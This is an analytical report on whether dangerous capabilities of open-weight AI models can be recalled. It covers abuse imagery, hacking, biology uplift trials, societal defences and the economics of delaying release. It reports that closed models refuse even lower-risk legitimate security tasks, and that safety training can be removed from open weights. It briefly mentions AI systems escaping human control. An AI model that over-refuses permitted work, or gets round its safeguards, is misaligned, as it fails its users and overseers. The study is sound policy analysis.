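Governments have mostly responded by targeting the people who make and share the images. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK government went further in February 2025 by introducing an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse images. The ban on possession comes closest to a recall, because it gives everyone who holds such a model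 a reason to delete it. But police would still have to find the copies, and the general-purpose models from which people make these tools would remain available. EU law was still incomplete in March 2026, when the IWF was asking lawmakers to criminalise AI child sexual abuse material in all its forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026).

Platforms can remove particular images and make the tools harder to find. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, the site that kept offering Stable Diffusion 1.5, banned models made to depict real people. In Britain, the Report Remove service lets children report sexual images of themselves. It received 1,894 submissions in 2025, and the IWF acted on 1,175 of them. Demand for it is growing. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in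 the first half of 2026 from children who believed an image of them was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may not have been made with AI.

Detection has helped least. The IWF's analysts often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they already know the victim it depicts. Some offenders now exploit the confusion by claiming that genuine evidence of abuse was AI-generated.

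Realistic image generation passes all four parts of the test, and probably has since 2023. The weights are public, the models run on ordinary computers, their safeguards do not stop determined users, and identical copies of the most popular version stayed online after it was removed. Laws and removals may well have reduced the harm, though nobody has measured by how much. They have not taken the ability away from anyone who already has the weights.

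### Routine hacking and the hardest exploits

Public models can do simple, well-documented hacking tasks, but not all the work that only a few specialists can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that models quickly solved easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning. When a first attempt failed, they seldom found another way. But by July, K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though only once in ten attempts.

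Safeguards do little to prevent such use. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave ten models security tasks, 860 of which asked them to demonstrate that a flaw was real or produce a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused all 860, including 157 rated as lower-risk. Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none. The closed models' refusals also affect legitimate users, who may have to turn to an open-weight model to check a minor flaw.

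The cost of an attack depends on how often it works. At K3's hosted price, one attempt at the 32-step attack costs at most $1,500. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an attacker can expect to pay up to

$1,500 ÷ 0.1 = $15,000

for each success. A single success in ten attempts is a poor guide to the true rate, so the real figure could be a few thousand dollars or several hundred thousand. For a simple task that a model usually gets right, the cost is trivial.

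Routine help with cyberattacks, such as finding simple flaws or writing basic attack code, can no longer be recalled. Many open-weight models offer it, some of them small enough to run without a hosting provider, and an attacker's requests can look much like a programmer's. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026 is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it, since attackers also use hosted models.

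It is becoming impossible to recall the ability to carry out a complete, unaided attack on a small, weakly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI have shown that models with public weights can do this, but not reliably, and anyone using K3 still depends on a host or rented hardware. A host that watched for repeated attack attempts could ban the customer, but that control will weaken as smaller models catch up.

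In July, K3 could not produce a full exploit against well-protected software such as a modern browser, which is the hardest kind of exploit development. This suggests that the window for keeping this capability out of open-weight models was still open in the summer. K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash have since done far better than K3 on Moonshot AI's own exploit test, but that does not establish that either can produce a full browser exploit. If one of them can, little else would prevent misuse, given how rarely V4.1-Flash refuses. The window is best described as closing until someone independent tests the newer models.

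### What open models know about biology

An AI model could help someone misuse biology by answering expert questions, helping a novice plan, or guiding laboratory work. The evidence is strongest for answering expert questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own first release, Beam, on four written tests. The non-profit SecureBio or its experts supplied human scores for each test.

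| Test | Questions | Human reference score | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | Beam, 61% |

The human scores are for specialists, most of whom answered questions matched to their expertise. On every test except the one on research problems, a model got credit only if it picked all the correct statements and no incorrect ones. All 13 models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, where the lowest model score was 48.3%. Their results were more mixed on two computer-based design tasks with ten targets each. Eleven models solved every target in one task at least once, but the best average score on the other was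 46%.

These tests show that people no longer need a closed model to get expert-level answers. However, a developer ran them on its own model and its competitors', and a model that answers written questions well may still be unable to guide someone through an experiment. As recently as August 2025, the modified gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues tested generally did no better in biology than the closed o3.

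Most open-weight models also answer many requests that they should refuse. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. When Reflection AI ran this benchmark on the same 13 open-weight models, Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%.

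Even these rates probably overstate the protection. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) found that half of the 18 models it checked often hedged on sensitive requests and then helped anyway, which a simple count of refusals misses. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone takes each question to whichever model will answer it. The least protected capable model then matters more than the average one. People can also undo the training that makes Beam refuse. Reflection AI filtered personal data and explicit material out of Beam's training text but has put off filtering for specific dangers until future models, so knowledge of those dangers is still in the weights.

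### Whether models help novices in practice

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Researchers then tested whether a novice could use such knowledge.

AI models seem to help novices with biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a set of difficult problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the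 best results the models could produce. Nearly 90% of participants said safeguards gave them little trouble.

In laboratory work, by contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for novices with AI in completing a core sequence of three tasks. In this randomised trial, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for work with viruses. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received a protocol or any training beyond safety and the use of AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

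The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the likely benefit at about 1.4 times, but the range included no benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites two earlier studies, an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and a RAND exercise on planning attacks, neither of which found a statistically significant benefit.

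One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire only by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by going back to the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 participants as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had actually used the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the bench was therefore

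12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%, not 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%.

Many of the others failed before their manual skill could matter, often because the model gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who attempted the task had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who see through bad advice may also be better in the laboratory.

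All of these trials with published comparisons used closed models from mid-2025 or earlier. If biology follows the general pattern, open-weight models would have reached that level by the spring of 2026, even with a ten-month lag behind closed models, the longest recent estimate. Reflection AI did run a small trial with open-weight models, in which novices worked on a plan with either Beam or K3. It tested whether Beam adds to the help K3 already gives, but it had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helps.

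### Where each capability stands

| Capability level | Window | Evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images, including sexual images of real people | Closed | Public models run on home computers; identical copies survived removal; Casper and colleagues on the tools offenders use | 2022 to 2025 |
| Realistic video of the same kind | Closed | IWF found 3,443 abuse videos, up from 13, though it does not say which tools made them | 2025 |
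| Routine hacking assistance | Closed | Easy and medium challenges solved in Liu and colleagues; almost no refusals by open models in *CyberDualEval* | February to November 2026 |
| Unaided attack on a small, weakly defended network | Closing | K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, in tests by UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 |
| Full exploits against well-protected software | Closing | K3 produced none; newer open models did well on a developer's own test | July to November 2026 |
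| Unaided attack on a well-defended network | Open | Two closed OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network; no open-weight model is known to have done so | December 2026 |
| Expert-level answers to written biology questions | Closed | Open models beat specialists on four tests run by Reflection AI | November 2026 |
| Helping novices with biological work at a computer | Closing | Large benefit from closed models in Zhang and colleagues; no comparable trial of open ones | February 2026 |
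| Getting novices through complex laboratory work | Open, but disputed | No significant benefit in Hong and colleagues, using 2025 models | February 2026 |

Experts disagree most about the last row. Some took the laboratory trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the protection is weak in any case, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They have laboratory experience, but they also work at SecureBio, which produces many of the tests that have caused concern. The reanalysis supports them on one point, that better advice would have removed part of the obstacle. It does not show how many novices would then complete the whole sequence, where each further step is another chance to fail.

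Developers also rate the risks of broadly similar models differently. OpenAI classes its closed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, meaning that it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and adds safeguards for that reason. Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited". The same model could receive both ratings, because Reflection AI considers only whether Beam materially increases the risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose.

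No disaster has yet provided evidence on these questions. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats a major attack with AI assistance as a credible prospect and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first might happen. Repeating the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model and a group limited to the internet would be a less harmful way to learn more. Marshall and colleagues point out that such studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. The 2025 trial ran from June to August, and its results appeared the following February, by which time its models were no longer the best available.

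## Whether society's defences can restore control

Nobody can recall a published model, but the damage people do with it also depends on how well others have prepared. If a company has already fixed a flaw in its software, a hacker gains nothing from a model that can find it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures adaptation, meaning that they reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper compares this with climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

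### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate adaptation with a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its systems. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, for example, and the state can make punishment likely. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive, for instance by training staff or letting only a few people open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company could plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them. For attacks on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the electricity grid.

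These measures work the same way whether a criminal uses published weights, stolen weights or a hosted model whose safeguards have failed. They also leave useful knowledge available to students and scientists.

Relying on society's defences requires thousands of organisations to act, whereas controlling a hosted model requires only one. Bernardi and colleagues warn that even well-understood measures may go unused because the people who should act do not know about them, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries fail to cooperate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely known.

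### Adaptation buffers and the timing rule

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading model first shows a capability, or when researchers can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner thinks governments should use this time to prepare, because they cannot keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. The cost of matching that level drops quickly, so a permanent ban would have to cover ever smaller computers and ever more people. Nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI risk also stresses. Even so, those controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

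A simple rule shows when a buffer is long enough. Let D be the number of months a defence takes, counted from the first demonstration in a closed model, and let L be the capability lag. Society is then exposed for

max(0, D − L) months.

Suppose the lag L is six months, which is within the range of recent estimates for hacking. A software fix that takes three months leaves no gap, but a vaccine programme that takes 36 months leaves a gap of 30 months. Doubling the lag to a year would still leave the vaccine programme 24 months short. Delaying a release by a few months therefore helps most when the defence takes a few months.

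The rule assumes that work begins on the day of the demonstration, and any delay adds to the gap. When AISI reported on December 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network, the model had already been available for at least six weeks, so part of that buffer was gone. Forecasting can shorten the gap by letting work begin earlier. If the 36-month vaccine programme started a year before the demonstration, the gap would shrink from 30 months to 18.

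Toner recommends lengthening buffers through better forecasts and limited delays before open release. She judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If she was right, that buffer has probably ended, because even the longest recent estimate of the lag is ten months. The laboratory trials leave it unclear whether models had reached that level.

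There may also be no buffer for adapting, because, as Toner points out, a new technique could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about adapting to several new threats within a few years, because the same institutions would have to deal with all of them. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well if AI systems themselves escape human control.

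### What happens when adoption is slow

A fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose that a fix comes out in month 3, and that half of the remaining unprotected systems install it every two months. The share still unprotected in month t is

0.5^((t − 3)/2).

| Months since the closed demonstration | Share of systems still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 (open-weight model appears) | 35% |
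| 9 | 13% |
| 12 | 4% |

This fix has a gap of zero under the timing rule, yet more than a third of systems are still unprotected when the open-weight model is released. The average exposure across all systems is only about a month, but out of a million systems, about 44,000 would still be vulnerable after a year. Attackers can search for these systems automatically.

Getting slow adopters to act is therefore as important as inventing the fix. Toner suggests a large programme to warn critical infrastructure operators about coming threats and help them rework their security. This would do little to shorten the three months, but it could greatly shorten the time slow adopters take to act.

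### When sharing helps defenders more

Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same tool. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines which side gains more from published research. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Published weights particularly help those who could not afford to train the model. How much defenders benefit depends on whether an effective defence exists and how much it costs to spread.

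Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up.

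Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing in 2020, when the main worry was the effect of machine-written text on society. Many of today's concerns are about models that attack software, and software is the easiest thing to repair by their criteria. Their framework therefore supports sharing more strongly for hacking than for impersonation or biology.

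Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examine what happens as both sides become more capable. Suppose that a program has N flaws, that an attacker finds a of them, and that defenders find d. If each side's finds are a random sample, defenders miss any given flaw with probability (N − d)/N. The attacker is left, on average, with

a × (N − d)/N

flaws that the defenders do not know about. If both sides find the same number in a program with 100 flaws, the result is:

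| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps defenders, because they miss fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one.

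The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to those defenders find. If both sides searched with the same open-weight model, they might find more of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour defenders.

A more serious problem is the model's assumption that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. Suppose instead that defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find. If each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker is left with x × (1 − fx/N) usable ones. This number peaks at x = N/(2f), which is more than N when f is below one half, so better tools keep helping attackers until both sides have found every flaw. If f is 20%, the attacker ends up with 80 usable flaws out of 100. Whether AI favours defence in cybersecurity therefore depends heavily on the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix.

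### Project Glasswing: finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is an unusually clear attempt to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, giving organisations that build or maintain important software access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's update that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

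Some partners also fixed the flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

Progress was slower for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow,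 since most of the reports were recent.

The public ledger of these flaws did not show that increase. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, compared two versions of it in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| Anthropic's ledger | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
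| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, but that is too harsh a measure, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 4,866 further flaws that maintainers know about, which makes the share fixed

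217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%.

This is far below half, but the ledger misses many repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total of fixed flaws. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice that total. Anthropic has also said that maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Some of the unfixed findings also matter little. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

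Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders if they act on what they find. If they don't, the overlap means that attackers are likely to find those flaws too.

Companies that repair their own code do much better than volunteer maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already generally available. They could change their own software without waiting for an outside maintainer. Open-source repair seems to be limited by maintainers' time, and a model that is better at finding flaws adds to their work.

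So far attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity knew of attacks using two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%. For comparison, Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck's figure for all software flaws was about 1.4%. The low rate is reassuring about flaws already public, many of which have patches. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands still undisclosed, because attackers may not have found them yet.

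On November 4, two days after the ledger's update, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. Nobody has shown that it matches Mythos Preview, so the head start may not be over. But defenders had already had nearly seven months, about the upper end of AISI's estimate of the lag. Large companies used that time well, but much of the open-source software they also depend on was still unrepaired.

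### The attacks of autumn 2026

Early in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that software makers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

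Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using software designed for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and had not yet turned to the many newly discovered ones.

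The rise may have been sharp. Nippon.com reported in November that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these attacks are thought to involve AI, but neither the Japanese nor the British figures show how many involved open weights. Attackers can also buy resold access to a hosted model instead of waiting for an open one, so in practice the buffer can end before L months have passed.

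According to CyberScoop, the NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. An individual organisation can therefore protect itself with measures that already exist. Anthropic recommends several that do not depend on a patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs. Across society, however, attacks rose even though the defences were well known, because many organisations had not adopted them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

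The NCSC's advice became more demanding on December 1, after the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest network. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) is addressed to every organisation, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. But maintainers needed two weeks on average just to write a patch for a serious flaw.

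Advocates of open weights think wider access would help defenders catch up. In July 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Many of the signatories publish or host open models. Claude Security's results partly support this argument, because they show that a widely available model can speed up repairs as well as discovery. Open weights would also suit organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company, or whose legitimate requests closed models refuse. But open-source repairs fell behind even though Glasswing's partners already had a better model than almost any attacker, and helping more people find flaws does not by itself give maintainers more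 time to fix them.

### Biology: slower defences

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that biology will strongly favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed and bought Covid-19 vaccines.

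Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. Every American adult was eligible for one by April 2021, about 15 months after the genome was published. Amodei's estimate of several years is therefore too long for a rich country facing a virus for which vaccines work well. It is about right for the world as a whole, since fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Some viruses are also much harder to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which there is still no vaccine.

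The timing rule is even less favourable for a new virus, because nobody can design a vaccine against it until it has been identified. During the buffer, governments can only prepare the factories, trial networks and general methods. Toner suggests investing in vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses, which would allow more of the work to be done during the buffer.

Other defences do not depend on knowing the pathogen. The costs of respirators and air filters in the table below are illustrations based on assumed prices.

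| Defence | Coverage | Lead time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Customers of companies that screen; by a common estimate, members of the main industry group have about 80% of commercial capacity | Months for one company, probably years for binding rules in most countries | Mainly staff time to check suspicious orders |
| Pathogen surveillance | Places where someone tests patients, travellers or sewage | Months to start, years for wide coverage | Continuing, and rises with the number of sites |
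| Vaccines | Usually one pathogen at a time | 11 months to the first approval for Covid-19, years for most of the world | More than $10 billion for Operation Warp Speed |
| Protective equipment | Most airborne pathogens, for those who wear it properly | Days from a stockpile, months without one | $1.5 billion for 50 million reusable respirators at $30 each |
| Cleaner indoor air | Everyone in the treated rooms | Weeks for portable filters, years for new ventilation | $500 million for a million rooms at $500 each |

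Screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer, is a form of avoidance. Attackers can look for a company that does not check, so covering 80% of production capacity does not stop 80% of them. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. Those rules relied on conditions attached to federal research money, which do not reach private buyers, so Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks by providers among the measures that would make society more resilient.

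Disease surveillance reduces infections only by letting other responses start sooner, so its benefit depends on having a response ready, such as handing out respirators. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days (five doublings) earlier means responding when there are 1/32 as many cases.

Respirators and air-cleaning equipment can be in place before an attack. In a well-mixed room, raising the rate at which clean air replaces the old from two room volumes an hour to six would cut the concentration of airborne virus to about a third. Unlike a vaccine, the equipment would also work against the next airborne pathogen, and against ordinary flu in the meantime.

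Partial coverage is also worth more in biology than in cybersecurity. An unpatched computer stays vulnerable however many others have the patch, but people who avoid infection also protect those around them. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others, that respirators cut transmission by 40%, and that cleaner air cuts the remainder by 50%. Each case then leads to

3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

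new ones, so the outbreak shrinks even though neither measure would have stopped it alone. Real reductions could be much smaller, because people take respirators off at home and most buildings would not have filters for years.

These defences are the best reply to Amodei. He compares the speed of an attack with the speed of a vaccine, but a society with enough respirators and clean air could slow an outbreak while it waited. The open letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, so it does not address his point about biology. Bernardi and colleagues partly answer him by arguing that restricting biological knowledge also slows the people developing treatments. That is a real drawback, though vetted scientists could get the knowledge through a hosted model.

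Amodei's argument still has force because the general defences are mostly unbuilt, and models can be released before they are ready. He would settle the disagreement by testing models before release. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how soon hospitals would have respirators or how many countries screen DNA orders. Finding that out would require drills and audits of the defences.

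### Which losses defence can reverse

Adaptation can make particular uses of a released model worthless, but it cannot reverse the release or remove the model's capabilities. Once everyone has patched a flaw, a model's ability to exploit it no longer matters, but the same model can be used to look for others. Similarly, DNA screening can stop someone from getting materials, but they keep the knowledge they gained from a model.

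Defence can restore control over harm, but how much depends on the kind of damage. Governments can compensate people who lose money, and even a manipulated vote can sometimes be repaired. Bernardi and colleagues note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. Deaths cannot be repaired, so avoidance and defence matter far more in biology, where remedies arrive late. Most of the cyberattacks of 2026 were preventable, but only for organisations that had prepared.

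A developer that discovers a serious danger after publishing a model's weights has to rely on other people's preparations. Tse and colleagues therefore count society's resilience among the factors that should determine whether a release is acceptable. By this standard, the same model could be safe enough for a well-prepared society and too dangerous for another, but a developer cannot release open weights only to the well-prepared one.

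## Deciding when a release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once it has. In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wild land showed that this kind of asymmetry gives waiting an added value, provided the wait brings information. The strength of this argument for delaying a model's release depends on what the developer can learn first and what its rivals do in the meantime.

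### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area of uncertain future value. Development would destroy it permanently, while preservation would leave the choice open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

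Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and they call the gain from keeping the decision open its quasi-option value. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines that value as the expected benefit of waiting minus the expected benefit of either going ahead now or giving up the project permanently, whichever is greater. Delay gains nothing if the decision-maker cannot learn more by waiting.

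Economists later disputed how widely the effect holds when people choose an amount, such as how many acres to develop. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the exceptions are unusual. They also note that the original result covers all-or-nothing choices, even when waiting has a downside. Publishing a particular model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so most of that dispute does not apply to it.

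An example with invented numbers shows how the effect works. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would benefit society by 10 units in each of two periods, but that there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause a loss of 150. Publishing now is worth, on average,

20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5.

A conventional analysis would recommend publishing, since 5 is more than nothing. Now suppose that the developer waits one period, finds out whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it is safe. Society loses the first period's benefit but avoids the disaster, so waiting is worth

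0.9 × 10 = 9.

The quasi-option value is 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting would still be better if the delay did less than 4 in further damage, beyond the benefit already lost in the first period.

The whole advantage of waiting comes from learning. If the developer waited and learned nothing, it would face the same expected loss of 15 with only one period of benefits left. Publishing would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would do better never to publish, and society would lose the 5 it could have gained from publishing at the start.

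### When a rival may publish first

Waiting looks less attractive if somebody else may publish an equivalent model. Suppose that a rival does so during the first period with probability q, and that its model brings society the same benefits and the same danger, so the rival's release is also worth 5. Waiting is now worth

(1 − q) × 9 + q × 5 = 9 − 4q.

Even if the rival is certain to publish, this comes to 5, the same as publishing now. So the common argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway can show that waiting is pointless, but not, by itself, that it does harm.

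Waiting does harm only if being second brings some further loss. The developer might permanently lose users, or society might come to rely on a rival's model with weaker safeguards. If that loss is 4, waiting is worth 9 − 8q, which is less than 5 when q exceeds 0.5.

| Chance that the rival publishes (q) | Waiting, if being second costs nothing | Waiting, if being second costs 4 | Publishing now |
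|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 25% | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 5 |

q can exceed one half even when no single rival is likely to release. If ten developers could each publish an equivalent, and each has an independent 7% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 52%. q also depends on how long the developer waits. Given the recent capability lag of two to ten months, a frontier developer that waits a year should expect someone else to publish an equivalent in that time, but probably not if it waits only three weeks.

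Rivals also respond to one another. Suppose two developers would each lose 4 by being second. If each expects the other to wait, both do best by waiting and get 9. If each expects the other to publish, both do best by publishing and get 5, because waiting would leave them with 1. The same two developers, with the same model and the same concern for safety, could end up with either outcome. A credible agreement to wait would help both by lowering q.

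### The unilateralist's curse

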